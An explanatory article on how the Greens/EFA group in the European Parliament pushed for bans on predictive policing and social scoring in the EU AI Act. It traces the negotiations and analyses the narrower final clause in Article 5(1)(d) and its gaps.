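# The Greens/EFA group and the AI Act's bans on predictive policing and social scoring

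## The group, the law and the two practices

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its articles set conditions for selling and using AI systems, but Article 5 bans some AI practices. One ban covers certain assessments of the risk that a person will commit a crime. Another covers social scoring, which means rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, with consequences for how authorities or companies treat them. While the bill was before the European Parliament, the Greens/EFA group pressed for broad versions of both bans.

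### The group and its negotiators

The Greens/European Free Alliance (Greens/EFA) is a political group in the European Parliament. Green parties make up most of it. The European Free Alliance adds regionalist and minority-nation parties such as the Republican Left of Catalonia, and the group's membership page, *Our MEPs*, also mentions Pirate and independent members. Pirate parties are small and grew out of campaigns over copyright and online privacy. They have their own views on surveillance, so a Pirate member's statement is not necessarily the group's position.

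The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Review of the 9th Legislature of the European Parliament* gives the group 72 of 705 seats, about a tenth, in May 2024, at the end of the 2019–2024 term in which the AI Act was passed. The European Parliament's official results give it 53 of 720 seats, or 7.36%, after the June 2024 election, and it still has 53. It needed votes from other groups to pass an amendment before the election, and it still does.

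The committee on civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE) and the committee on the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) shared responsibility for the bill. Their lead negotiators, called rapporteurs, were Dragoș Tudorache of the liberal Renew group for LIBE and Brando Benifei of the Socialists and Democrats for IMCO. The groups without a lead role appointed shadow rapporteurs to negotiate on their behalf. Greens/EFA appointed the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky in LIBE and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak in IMCO.

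Both members commented in the Greens/EFA (2024) press release on the final vote. The headline, which welcomed a "historic step", is the group's, but the assessments below it are the members' own. Lagodinsky carefully said that the Act would ban AI "used in certain instances of predictive policing". Campaign organisations, which were separate from the group, often wanted the same things, but they took no part in the negotiation and did not have to accept a compromise.

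### From proposal to law

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law of this kind. Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit, must then agree on a single text. The Commission published its proposal in April 2021, and during 2022 members of the two committees tabled more than three thousand amendments. Tabling an amendment takes little effort, and a group can use exactly the wording it wants. The amendments are therefore good evidence of what a group asked for, but not of what it could expect to get.

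The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, according to the chronology at European Sources Online. Parliament followed on 14 June 2023 with its mandate, the position its negotiators would take into the talks. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a summary of the adopted text, records 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions, and lists both predictive policing and social scoring among the banned practices. Well over 400 of the votes in favour came from outside Greens/EFA, so the group can claim only part of the credit for the mandate.

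Parliament, Council and Commission then negotiated behind closed doors in a trilogue. The fifth and last round took place on 6–8 December 2023, according to a note by the Council of the EU. Officials spent part of January 2024 aligning the recitals with the articles. Parliament approved the result on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which contains the text Parliament voted on, shows additions to the Commission's proposal in bold italics but does not show who asked for them.

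The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply on different dates. The bans came first and have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Authorities could enforce them only from 2 August 2025. About a year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that nobody had yet announced an enforcement action.

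Officials had to align the recitals with the articles because the two have different functions. The articles contain the rules, and the recitals are the numbered paragraphs before them in which the lawmakers give their reasons. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an explainer on an independent legal information site, explains that a recital has no binding force of its own but guides authorities and courts when they interpret the articles. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from what an article provides. A negotiator who gets a limit into a recital instead of an article therefore gains an argument, possibly a good one, for a later court case, but not a rule.

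On 4 February 2025, the Commission published guidelines that explain, with examples, how it interprets each ban in Article 5. The guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes on its page *Prohibited practices*, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the article means.

### Predicting crime and scoring people

Predictive policing uses data to forecast who will offend or where crime will occur, so that police or courts can act on the forecast. The difference between these two forms strongly affects what the law covers.

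Person-based prediction rates individuals or groups. ProKid, which Dutch police began to pilot in 2009, rated children under twelve. It used police records of incidents in which a child had appeared as a suspect, victim or witness, and records about people at the child's address. It gave each child a colour code for the risk of getting into trouble later, which was then used to decide whether to alert the youth care services. A child could thus attract police attention partly because of what other members of the household had done.

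Place-based prediction rates streets or districts by their risk of crime. The Dutch police also use this form, in their Crime Anticipation System, which divides the map into squares of 125 by 125 metres. The system uses past crimes, neighbourhood statistics and the distance to the homes of known suspects to map where burglaries and certain other crimes are most likely in the coming period. Commanders use the map to decide where to send patrols. The system doesn't score individual residents, but it uses data about them and they encounter the extra patrols, so place-based prediction is not fully separate from prediction about people.

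Much of the dispute is also about profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as behaviour or reliability. ProKid is profiling in this sense, but a map based only on the dates and addresses of past burglaries is not.

A patrol or a referral is one of the milder consequences a forecast can have. *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a campaign paper by the network European Digital Rights (EDRi), the legal charity Fair Trials and five other organisations, also lists stop and search, questioning, arrest, detention and prosecution. It says that courts and probation services use such assessments too, and that there can be consequences outside criminal justice, such as the loss of welfare payments.

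That last item borders on social scoring. The usual example is Chinese. In the city of Rongcheng, residents started with 1,000 points. Officials deducted points for things like traffic offences and added them for good deeds, and the total put each person in a grade. A high grade brought better loan terms and a discount on heating, while a low one brought restrictions. So records of conduct from many parts of life go in, and decisions about credit or services, which may have nothing to do with that conduct, come out. (Much of the record-keeping in Rongcheng was manual. The AI Act would reach such a scheme only where an AI system did the rating.)

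In the 2024 press release, Van Sparrentak cited the Dutch child benefits scandal in support of the Act as a whole, but did not call it social scoring. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and it had used a risk-scoring model to select claims for checking. Whether the ban on social scoring covers a fraud model of that kind depends on the ban's wording.

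### Prohibited or high-risk

The AI Act can deal with a dangerous use of AI, such as software that scores each person in police files on their likelihood of offending, in two main ways. It can prohibit the practice, or class the system as high-risk and allow it on conditions.

If the practice is prohibited, the force may not use the software and no company may sell it for that purpose. *Chapter II*, a commentary on the same legal information site, states that no assessment, documentation or consent makes a banned practice lawful. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, but each member state decides whether, and how much, its own public authorities can be fined.

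If the system is high-risk, the force may go ahead. The company that supplies it has to manage risks, document how the system works and carry out a conformity assessment before selling it. The force becomes what the Act terms a deployer, and the text in the European Commission's *Article 26* gives it a list of duties. It must:

- follow the supplier's instructions and put competent, trained people with real authority in charge of oversight;
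- make sure that the data it feeds in are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and tell the supplier and the supervising authority if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk;
- keep the automatic logs for at least six months;
- check that the system is in the EU database of high-risk systems, and leave it alone if it is not.

As a public body, the force must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. Lagodinsky counted these assessments among the improvements the group had won.

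Several of the duties are weaker for police. Deployers must normally tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but for law enforcement Article 26 refers instead to the EU's data protection directive for police, which lets states delay or withhold this information. The duty to report problems does not cover sensitive operational data. Police systems also go into a section of the database that the public cannot search. A person with a high score may therefore never learn of it and so have little chance to contest it.

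The bans also took effect earlier than the high-risk duties, and the gap has grown. The bans have applied to old and new systems alike since February 2025. The high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amends the Act, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the group of systems that includes police risk assessment, on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in service by then that are intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly. In December 2026, therefore, the AI Act imposes almost no requirements on a police force's use of a system that is classed as high-risk rather than banned. Data protection law applies either way.

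EDRi and its partners argued that conditions could never be enough for predictive systems in criminal justice. Police data record where officers have looked for crime and whom they have stopped, so a model that learns from those data will send officers back to the same people and areas. The organisations claimed that *all* such systems will reinforce discrimination, which they could assert but not demonstrate in a two-page paper. They also objected that a person suffers consequences before doing what the system predicts, which they consider incompatible with the presumption of innocence. This second objection does not depend on the claim about discrimination, and seems harder for a supporter of the high-risk route to answer. Human oversight and representative data are remedies for wrong scores, but they do little to answer someone who thinks that the police should not treat people as suspects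 because of a forecast, however accurate.

### What the Commission proposed in 2021

The Commission proposed to classify some crime prediction systems as high-risk, which would have made them lawful on conditions. An annex to the proposal listed police systems that assess the risk of a person offending or reoffending, and systems that predict offences by profiling people or by assessing their personality traits or past criminal behaviour. The list did not include forecasts about places that involved no profiling, so the high-risk conditions would not have applied to them.

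Social scoring was on the prohibited list from the start, but only when done by public authorities or on their behalf. An insurer, a landlord or an online platform could have scored people without violating the ban.

The text already contained the principle of a ban on social scoring, and Greens/EFA had to extend it to private companies. For crime prediction, the group first had to persuade a majority that the practice belonged in Article 5 at all, since the text contained no ban on it.

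## The broad ban on predictive policing that Parliament adopted in 2023

In June 2023 a majority in Parliament adopted a mandate that moved the use of AI to make crime predictions about people from the high-risk list, where the Commission had placed it, to the prohibited practices in Article 5. Greens/EFA had asked for this and for more, but so had some liberals and a large coalition of campaign organisations.

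### The arguments for a ban

The group's own published case for the ban was brief. In Greens/EFA's press release on the June vote, *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023), Lagodinsky counted predictive policing among "the most unethical and undemocratic practices", along with others on the list of bans, such as biometric mass surveillance and emotion recognition. He said countries like Russia and China already used such applications, to the detriment of fundamental rights and civil liberties. The release does not mention the presumption of innocence, and its only specific point about discrimination concerns facial recognition.

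Recital 26a of the mandate that the group welcomed gives three grounds for a ban: the risk of discrimination, human dignity and the presumption of innocence. The two rapporteurs had used all three in their April 2022 draft. Fair Trials' *EU Parliament votes for landmark ban on "discriminatory and unjust" predictive policing* quotes Tudorache as saying that predictive policing "goes against the presumption of innocence". Benifei made the same point to the LIBE committee and complained of a lack of evidence that the techniques are accurate.

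In EU law, the presumption of innocence protects suspects and accused persons in criminal proceedings. Defenders of predictive policing can therefore argue that it does not apply to a forecast, which convicts nobody and is made before there is a case. This argument is convincing when a forecast leads to an extra patrol car, but much less so when it leads to detention. Statewatch's *Civil society calls on the EU to prohibit predictive and profiling AI*, an appeal from March 2022, lists loss of liberty among the possible consequences of a forecast. Judges in many countries may already keep a suspect in custody because they fear another offence, so supporters of a ban have to explain why a statistical forecast is worse than a judge's. Their best answer is probably that the statistical forecast depends on what other people with similar records did, which the person concerned can hardly rebut.

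The comparison with Russia and China is weaker. It is a warning about governments that courts do not restrain, and it has little bearing on the tools the ban would have removed, which police in EU countries such as the Netherlands and Germany were using.

### What police hoped for and what evaluators found

Police have a reasonable case for trying such tools. They cannot patrol every street, and after a break-in the risk of burglary tends to rise for a while in nearby homes, a pattern criminologists call near repeats. Experienced officers know this, but software can check every new report against the pattern. The argument for scoring people is similar. Custody officers must constantly judge who is likely to reoffend, and a model trained on thousands of earlier cases might do so more consistently.

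Trials of predictive policing have had modest results. Dominik Gerstner's *Predictive Policing in the Context of Residential Burglary* (2018) evaluated PRECOBS, a German program that flags areas where one burglary is likely to be followed by others nearby. Police in and around Stuttgart and Karlsruhe tried it for six months in 2015 and 2016. Gerstner concluded that any reduction in burglary was probably moderate, and found it hard to separate the program's effect from other changes in the crime rate. *Predictive policing: lessen voor de toekomst* (2017), by Mali, Bronkhorst-Giesen and den Hengst, studied a pilot of the Dutch Crime Anticipation System and could not show that it reduced burglary.

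The best-documented European example of person-based prediction is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool of Durham police in England. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald and colleagues, 2018) describes how its developers trained it on about 104,000 custody events, using 34 pieces of information about each person, most of them about past offending and two based on postcode. The tool put people into three classes: likely to commit a serious offence within two years, likely to commit only a less serious one, or unlikely to offend. On later cases not used in training, it chose the right class about 63% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. The developers tuned it to overestimate risk rather than underestimate it, and many of its errors therefore fell on people who did not go on to offend as predicted.

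These tools have spread despite the thin evidence. In *Automated Racism* (2025), Amnesty International UK counted at least 33 British police forces that had used crime prediction, 32 of them to make predictions about places and 11 about individuals. Amnesty wants a ban, and its survey does not measure the tools' accuracy.

Benifei's complaint about accuracy therefore looks fair. The discrimination argument is harder to test, because the German, Dutch and English evaluations did not measure whether the tools treated ethnic groups differently. Fair Trials said it was proven that these systems reinforce discrimination, but it relied on case studies and research into biased police data rather than a comparison of policing with and without the software. Its claim rests largely on the plausible argument that biased data leads to biased policing.

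### How biased records feed back into patrols

Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same number of drug offences. Officers have patrolled North more heavily, so police records contain 60 offences from North and 40 from South.

1. The software learns from the records and ranks North as the riskier district.
2. The commander sends all ten spare patrols to North, where each of them records five offences. The total for North rises to 110, while South stays at 40.
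3. The software learns from the new records. North now accounts for 73% of recorded offences instead of 60%, so the forecast for North looks even better founded than before.

Residents of the two districts still offend at the same rate. If the commander had divided the patrols six to four, in line with the records, they would have recorded 30 offences in North and 20 in South, leaving North's share at 60%. The bias would not have grown, but collecting more data this way would never correct it.

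The feedback loop depends on who finds the crime. Police discover most drug offences themselves, whereas victims report most burglaries, wherever the patrols are. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign and colleagues analysed the loop mathematically and found that reports from residents weaken it but do not remove it. They also showed that correcting the data before the software learns from them can prevent the loop, for example by giving less weight to offences found where the software had sent officers. Supporters of the high-risk route can cite this result as a reason to regulate such systems instead of banning them.

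The same thing can happen to a person. Police stop someone with a high score more often, the stops produce more records, and the records raise the score. This bias is difficult to correct for because nobody knows what officers would have found if they had stopped other people as often.

### From a resolution to a draft ban

Parliament had opposed predictive policing before it began work on the details of the AI Act. In October 2021 it adopted a resolution on AI in criminal law by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. The resolution opposed police use of AI to predict the behaviour of individuals or groups from past conduct, group membership, location and similar characteristics. According to Fair Trials' *MEPs approve report opposing predictive AI*, a clear majority rejected attempts to amend the committee's text.

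Those totals do not show how each group voted, but members of Greens/EFA later relied on the resolution. *Amendment 1* (Breyer, Daly and colleagues, 2023) cited it to support a ban on AI that analyses people's behaviour in public spaces. The signatories included Patrick Breyer, a member of the German Pirate Party who sat with Greens/EFA, many Green members, and members of other groups.

The resolution had no legal force, and Parliament was not consistent. Only two weeks later, it backed a wider mandate that would let Europol, the EU's police agency, develop AI tools for policing, according to Computer Weekly's *EU lawmakers propose limited ban on predictive policing systems*.

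Campaigners meanwhile worked on the AI Act itself. Fair Trials had called for a ban in September 2021, and on 1 March 2022 it published an open letter with EDRi and other organisations. Computer Weekly's *Ban predictive policing systems in EU AI Act, says civil society* put the number of signatories at 38, and a later article in the same publication put it at 45.

The draft by the rapporteurs, Tudorache and Benifei, followed in April 2022. It added a prohibition on AI systems "for making individual risk assessments of natural persons", on the grounds that predictive policing violates human dignity and the presumption of innocence. They moved much of the clause's wording, including the phrase about "personality traits and characteristics or past criminal behaviour", from the Commission's list of high-risk systems to the list of prohibited ones, which may be why the clause is so awkward to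 read.

The draft did not cover place-based prediction. Sarah Chander of EDRi told Computer Weekly that it was a landmark, but that systems that profile neighbourhoods could also expose poor and racialised communities to more discriminatory policing. Griff Ferris of Fair Trials wanted the ban to cover systems that target areas.

### What members tabled in 2022

Lagodinsky's amendments became more ambitious during the year. Parltrack's *Activities of Sergey Lagodinsky related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a page in an independent database of parliamentary records, lists 601 of them. In the legal affairs committee in March 2022, he proposed changing the recital on high-risk police systems. Parltrack runs deleted and inserted words together, so the amended wording is uncertain, but he seems to have left crime prediction on the high-risk list and added a sentence about transparency.

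In June 2022 he proposed a ban in the two lead committees. His Amendment 1318 would have stopped police, courts, border authorities and other public bodies from using AI to predict offences or "rule-breaking" by analysing or profiling people, groups or locations. The ban would have prevented police from using even a predictive district map based only on old burglary reports. Parltrack lists amendments under each member's name and does not show whether he tabled this one on behalf of the group. But he was the group's negotiator in LIBE, so the amendment is a good guide to what Greens/EFA wanted.

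Two of his other amendments went further. One would have prohibited any AI practice likely to harm the essence of a fundamental right, and the other would have banned systems that constantly monitor people at work or in education to predict or deter rule-breaking. Neither is in the Article 5 that Parliament adopted.

Members of Renew tabled their own bans at the same time. Parltrack's *Activities of Samira Rafaela related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows that Rafaela, a Dutch liberal, submitted the rapporteurs' clause word for word as Amendment 1223. Her Amendment 1290 would have banned all "predictive, profiling and risk assessment AI systems in law enforcement and criminal justice". It was shorter than Lagodinsky's and in some respects wider, because it also covered systems that did not predict offences. Sophia in 't Veld, also of Renew, resubmitted the rapporteurs' recital on the presumption of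 innocence, according to Parltrack's *97 Amendments of Sophia in 't Veld related to 2021/0106(COD)*.

### The adopted clause, phrase by phrase

The committees approved a compromise in May 2023, and the full Parliament adopted it on 14 June. In Parliament's text, Amendment 224 adds the ban to Article 5(1) as point (da), and Amendment 50 adds recital 26a, which contains the reasons for it.

| | Rapporteurs' draft, April 2022 | Lagodinsky's Amendment 1318, June 2022 | Amendment 224, June 2023 |
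|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Sellers and users | Public authorities as users | Sellers and users |
| Whom or what the system assesses | Individuals | Individuals, groups, locations | Individuals and groups |
| What it predicts | Criminal offences | Criminal and other offences, rule-breaking | Criminal and administrative offences |
| What the prediction is based on | Profiling, or people's traits or past crimes | Any data analysis or profiling | Profiling, or people's traits (including location) or past crimes |

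The adopted clause banned risk assessments of people "or groups thereof", where the draft had referred to individual assessments. That wording would have covered software that rates a family or a suspected gang, even if nobody in it received a personal score.

The phrase "offending or reoffending" extends the ban beyond police work. "Offending" covers a tool that tries to identify future burglars among people with no record. "Reoffending" covers scores that help a court decide on bail or a prison decide on early release, where risk assessment has a much longer history. The clause has no exception for a score that only supports a human decision.

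Administrative offences are breaches that authorities punish without a criminal trial, usually with a fine. Countries define them differently, but breaches of traffic and tax rules are typical examples. The reference to them may have been added late, since it does not appear in the clause that Fair Trials published after the committee vote in May. It brought the ban closer to the "other offences" in Lagodinsky's amendment, although plain rule-breaking, such as a breach of school rules, remained outside the ban.

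Parliament's text mentions location only as "the person's location", in a list of personal characteristics. Under the ban, a system could not have raised someone's score because of the neighbourhood they live in. This addresses one complaint, that postcodes can stand in for ethnicity or poverty, but it does not ban rating the neighbourhood itself.

The Commission's high-risk list had already included a reference to past criminal behaviour, but the reference had a far greater effect in a prohibition. A person's criminal record is among the most useful predictors of further offences, and most of the information in the Durham tool concerned criminal history. Under Parliament's mandate, the developer of such a tool could not have avoided the ban by removing postcodes and keeping only convictions.

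Recital 26a mentions fraud prediction, but the article does not. The article could still have covered a fraud model that profiled people to predict a criminal or administrative offence, and the recital would have helped a court reach that conclusion. But the recital refers only to systems used by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf, so it gives less help with a model run by a welfare office. The article's wording is not limited to particular users, and would have covered even a supermarket that used AI to score its customers as likely shoplifters.

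The wording leaves the ban's scope unclear, because the condition "based on profiling" follows both the risk that a person will offend and the prediction of an offence. If it qualifies both, the ban covered assessments of individuals only where they relied on profiling or on the listed traits and records. If it qualifies only the prediction of offences, the ban covered every AI assessment of a person's risk of offending. Recital 26a fits the first, narrower reading better, because it ties predictions, profiles and risk assessments to profiling or personal traits.

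### Maps built from crime reports

On either reading, the clause probably did not cover a map made only from the times and places of past crimes. Such a map rates streets, and making it does not require profiling people or assessing their character. The software does not assess groups of people either, and the offender in a burglary report is often unknown, although a campaigner could argue that these reports are records of the "past criminal behaviour" of groups. PRECOBS, which works from reported burglaries, would most likely have remained lawful.

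The Dutch Crime Anticipation System is a harder case because its map takes account of where suspects live, which is information about particular people and what police think they have done. A court could well have decided that this was a prediction based on personal characteristics. The police might then have deleted that input and kept the rest of the map.

The Law Society of Ireland's *EU ban for AI social-scoring and biometric profiling* (2023) reported the vote of 14 June as support for a full ban on AI for predictive policing, which overstated what the text would ban. Members also voted on the whole mandate, so the result does not show how many would have supported this clause on its own.

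### Who can claim the ban

In the press release on the June vote, Lagodinsky said that the Commission had proposed none of the new bans, and called them "a big win for our group". His claim about the Commission is correct for predictive policing but needs qualifying for biometric surveillance, because the Commission had proposed a limited ban on live facial recognition by police. The bans were a win in the sense that the group got much of what it wanted, but it is doubtful that the group was their main cause.

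The two lead rapporteurs put the ban into their draft two months before Lagodinsky's Amendment 1318, and neither belonged to Greens/EFA. The cover of the committee report (European Parliament, 2023) lists five rapporteurs, including those who wrote opinions for other committees. Only Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate who wrote the culture and education committee's opinion, was from the group. Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat, also publicly supported a ban, and by May 2023 Fair Trials had more than 50 organisations in its coalition. Parliament's mandate would very likely have included a ban on scoring individuals even without Greens/EFA.

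The group can more plausibly claim credit for some of the clause's breadth. Recital 26a covers systems used "to make predictions, profiles or risk assessments", words that appear in Lagodinsky's amendment but not in the rapporteurs' draft. The recital and the amendment also share the odd form "offence(s)". However, campaign organisations were circulating amendments too, and members of several groups drew on them, so the shared wording does not prove that his office wrote it. The largest difference between his text and the rapporteurs' was the word "locations", which he did not get into the ban.

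## The narrower ban in the final law and its gaps

Parliament took its mandate into negotiations with national governments that had not asked for any ban on predictive policing. The Council's December 2022 position had left police risk assessment on the high-risk list. The final Act's ban covers only some person-based prediction.

### What the governments wanted

The governments mainly argued that police need these tools. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) is a note of 17 October from the Spanish presidency, which negotiated for the governments. It describes predictive policing as "an important tool" for effective police work, but cites no evaluation to support this.

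As a compromise, the presidency suggested a short addition to the ban on social scoring. It would have barred police from restricting a person's rights "based solely on the AI output" when nobody supervised the system and there was no reasonable suspicion. Police could still have scored anyone, as long as an officer decided what to do with the score.

The Council also wanted to take crime analytics off the high-risk list. Crime analytics software searches large data sets for hidden patterns involving people. The presidency argued that it affects fundamental rights less than predictive policing does, and the final list has no entry for it.

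In the Council of the European Union's second note titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), dated 24 November, the presidency acknowledged the governments' "very limited flexibilities" on the bans. It proposed a small concession: they would accept a ban on individual predictive policing "in a limited and targeted way" and keep almost all the exceptions for police. Campaign organisations objected five days later in an open letter, ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), which urged the governments to regulate AI effectively in policing, migration control and national security.

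### The December bargain

The final trilogue took more than 30 hours. In *The Member States' Wish List*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Henning published a text that the Council presented during the talks. This text would have banned police from placing a person under criminal investigation solely because of an AI prediction, but only if they had no reasonable suspicion and nobody had meaningfully assessed the prediction. Police can stop people, visit their homes or put them on a watch list without opening a criminal investigation, so the ban would not have covered most uses of risk scores.

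Citing Euractiv, Henning wrote that Tudorache, the liberal rapporteur, seems to have supported the Council's demands at least for a time, as did Iratxe García Pérez, leader of the Socialists and Democrats. Benifei, the other rapporteur, opposed the demands, and Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on counter-demands with more bans. This account covers the whole package of bans and police exemptions, without specifying what anyone conceded on predictive policing or mentioning the Greens/EFA negotiators.

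In January 2024, the presidency told the governments that they had accepted "a limited and targeted ban on individual predictive policing", according to the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024). The presidency had proposed almost exactly that in November. Parliament still won changes to the Council's December text. The final ban applies to the risk assessment itself, whether or not an investigation follows, and binds companies that sell such systems as well as the police who use them.

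### The clause beside the mandate

Article 5(1)(d) of the Act differs from the ban in Parliament's mandate in these respects:

| | Mandate, June 2023 | Article 5(1)(d) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the system assesses | Individuals and groups | Individuals |
| What it predicts | Criminal and administrative offences | Criminal offences |
| Basis of the prediction | Profiling, or people's traits or past crimes | Solely profiling or people's traits |
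| Location | Named as a personal characteristic | Not in the article; recital 42 names place of residence |
| Exception | None | Support for a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts |

The word "solely" narrows the ban most. The mandate banned any score that used someone's profile to predict an offence, whatever else went into it. The Act bans a score only if it is based entirely on the person's profile or traits, so including other information can make it lawful.

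Parliament's ban would have covered a risk score that used data on a person's convictions. Past criminal behaviour does not appear in the final ban, but it does appear in the high-risk list's entry for police risk assessment. Including a conviction in the data may now help to keep a score outside the ban.

The exception covers AI that supports a person's assessment of whether someone is involved in a criminal activity, provided that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of two people whom police suspect of planning an armed robbery because they discussed buying weapons in chat groups on the dark web. Because police already have grounds for suspicion, they may use an AI system that combines records of where the suspects'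 cars have been with data on where crime is likely.

Dropping "groups" matters less than it appears from the table. In the European Commission's view, the ban still applies when a system assesses many people at once, or matches a person against a group profile, such as that of a typical terrorist. The ban no longer covers a score for a family or suspected gang as a unit if no member gets a score.

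Parliament also lost little on location. Its mandate mentioned location only as a characteristic of a person, and the European Commission's *Recital 42*, which explains the ban, still lists place of residence among such characteristics, along with nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car. Eunews (2023) made Parliament's position sound like a ban on crime maps when it reported during the December talks that Parliament wanted to ban predictive policing "based on profiles, location, or past criminal behavior".

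The removal of administrative offences weakens the ban. According to the European Commission, the ban will normally apply if a tax authority uses AI to pick out likely criminal tax offenders from traits such as dual nationality, place of birth and number of children. It does not apply if the authority is looking for tax irregularities in an administrative investigation, even if the checks later produce evidence of a crime. An authority might therefore escape the ban by describing its purpose differently. However, a country cannot take an offence outside the ban just by calling it administrative, because the EU's Court of Justice also looks at the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty.

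The European Commission's guidelines narrow the ban further for private companies, although the article does not limit it to particular users. Under the guidelines, the ban would cover companies that exercise police powers, work on behalf of the police or have a legal duty to assess the risk of crime, as banks do for money laundering. It would not cover a company that profiles customers to protect its own business, if any prediction of crime is incidental. A supermarket that scores customers as likely shoplifters is a difficult case, because it is protecting its own business but the purpose of the score is to predict theft.

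### Three systems under both texts

Suppose that authorities in an EU country use three AI systems.

The first is a map that ranks streets by burglary risk, using only the times and places of past burglaries. Parliament's ban probably would not have covered it, and the Act's ban does not. Recital 42 excludes from the ban risk analysis that is not based on profiling people or on their traits, and the European Commission gives a very similar map as an example of what remains lawful. The map is not high-risk either, because point 6(d) of Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, covers police systems that assess a person's risk of offending, and the map assesses only streets. Its developer therefore does not have to document it or test it for bias under the high-risk rules.

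The second system scores residents on how likely they are to commit a terrorist offence, using their age, nationality, address, marital status and type of car. Both texts ban it. The European Commission's guidelines give it as an example, along with a police tool that rates children as likely offenders partly because a sibling, friend or parent has a high score. That tool resembles the Dutch ProKid system, though the guidelines do not name ProKid.

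The third tool estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend, using age, employment and criminal record, and an official consults it before deciding on early release. The ban in Parliament's mandate would have applied, since it covered reoffending and predictions based on past crimes. The European Commission considers such a tool lawful if it only supports the official's assessment of objective facts, such as past offences and the prisoner's progress towards rehabilitation. The tool is then high-risk under point 6(d), because the Act counts bodies that carry out criminal penalties as law enforcement authorities.

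A court might not readily accept this last reading. The exception in Article 5(1)(d) concerns a person's involvement in a criminal activity, which fits a suspect better than a prisoner who may never reoffend. But if the Commission is right, the delay to the high-risk duties has the odd result that, until December 2027, they apply to neither the reoffending score nor the burglary map.

### Where the ban can fail

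Because of the word "solely", developers can add something to a profile and argue that the ban no longer applies. The European Commission anticipated this and requires in its guidelines that any additional element be "real, substantial and meaningful", so a token entry in a database should not be enough. Beyond that, the guidelines call for case-by-case assessment, and the Future of Privacy Forum concluded that the clause does not entirely prohibit crime prediction.

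A stricter reading would close much of this gap. A criminal record is personal data, so a score that a computer calculates from convictions is still profiling, and a court could hold that it is based "solely" on profiling however many convictions go into it. But a developer has good arguments against this reading. Point 6(d) lists systems that assess the risk of offending "not solely" on the basis of profiling, so the lawmakers clearly expected some scores to remain lawful. The guidelines also treat past offences as objective facts that can support a human decision.

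A related worry is that human involvement may be nominal. An officer who has to review 200 scores in a morning will probably approve nearly all of them. The European Commission responds that having a human involved is not enough for the exception to apply, because the human assessment must already rest on facts about a crime. It also cites *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 judgment on airline passenger screening, in which the Court of Justice required staff to review each match individually, using objective criteria, to catch false positives and prevent discrimination.

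This answer is less convincing because some of the European Commission's examples do not follow it. In one, an AI system picks out someone in a crowd whose behaviour suggests they are about to commit a crime, and a person reviews the alert before anyone acts. The Commission puts this outside the ban, although the human assessment seems to begin only after the machine's. In another, a judge deciding whether to detain an accused person consults a tool that uses age group, social behaviour, income and employment. There are facts behind the accusation, but most of those inputs describe the person rather than the crime. The Act's requirement that trained staff oversee high-risk systems would help in both cases, but it does not apply yet.

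Campaigners have criticised the gap on place-based prediction most directly. Fair Trials' *Partial ban on ‘predictive’ policing and crime prediction systems*, published just after the December deal, objected that the ban leaves out geographic systems, which police forces across Europe use widely, despite evidence that they reinforce racism in policing. The European Commission replies in effect that place-based predictions do not, in principle, assess specific individuals. If police add a district's risk score to a resident's profile, the system becomes person-based and the ban can apply.

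Limiting the ban to predictions about individuals is reasonable if the aim is to stop authorities from judging people on predictions, as recital 42 suggests. But it does not address the harm that concerned Fair Trials. Residents of a heavily patrolled district face more stops whether or not anyone has scored them, and officers who follow a crime map can keep returning there. Critics have a stronger case against the high-risk list than against the ban. The Act does not require developers to test crime maps for bias, which even someone who thinks police should be allowed to use the maps might want.

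The fourth gap is the exclusion of national security. Fair Trials complained that this exclusion is historically vague and exempts whole systems from the Act, including its bans. An intelligence service could use the terrorism score described above without breaching Article 5. The governments had a legal argument for the exclusion, since the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. According to the Council of the European Union, Parliament seemed unwilling to accept the governments' original wording, but the governments kept an exclusion in the final text.

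The exclusion covers systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Under recital 24, a system built for an intelligence service comes under the Act if police use it for ordinary law enforcement. This distinction will be hard to apply in counter-terrorism, where police and intelligence services often work on the same cases. Outsiders will also find it hard to check how it is applied, because even ordinary police systems are registered in the non-public part of the EU database. Fair Trials objected to this secrecy as well.

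### How Greens/EFA judged the result

Greens/EFA did not make the campaigners' criticisms in its press release on the final vote. In it, Lagodinsky credited the group's efforts with the partial ban, and his only stated regret was that the protections against facial recognition "could have been more robust". He did not mention crime maps, the word "solely" or national security. He may have had other regrets that he left out of a release celebrating the law, since his own amendment shows that he had wanted the ban to cover locations. His phrase "certain instances of predictive policing" accurately describes what Parliament got.

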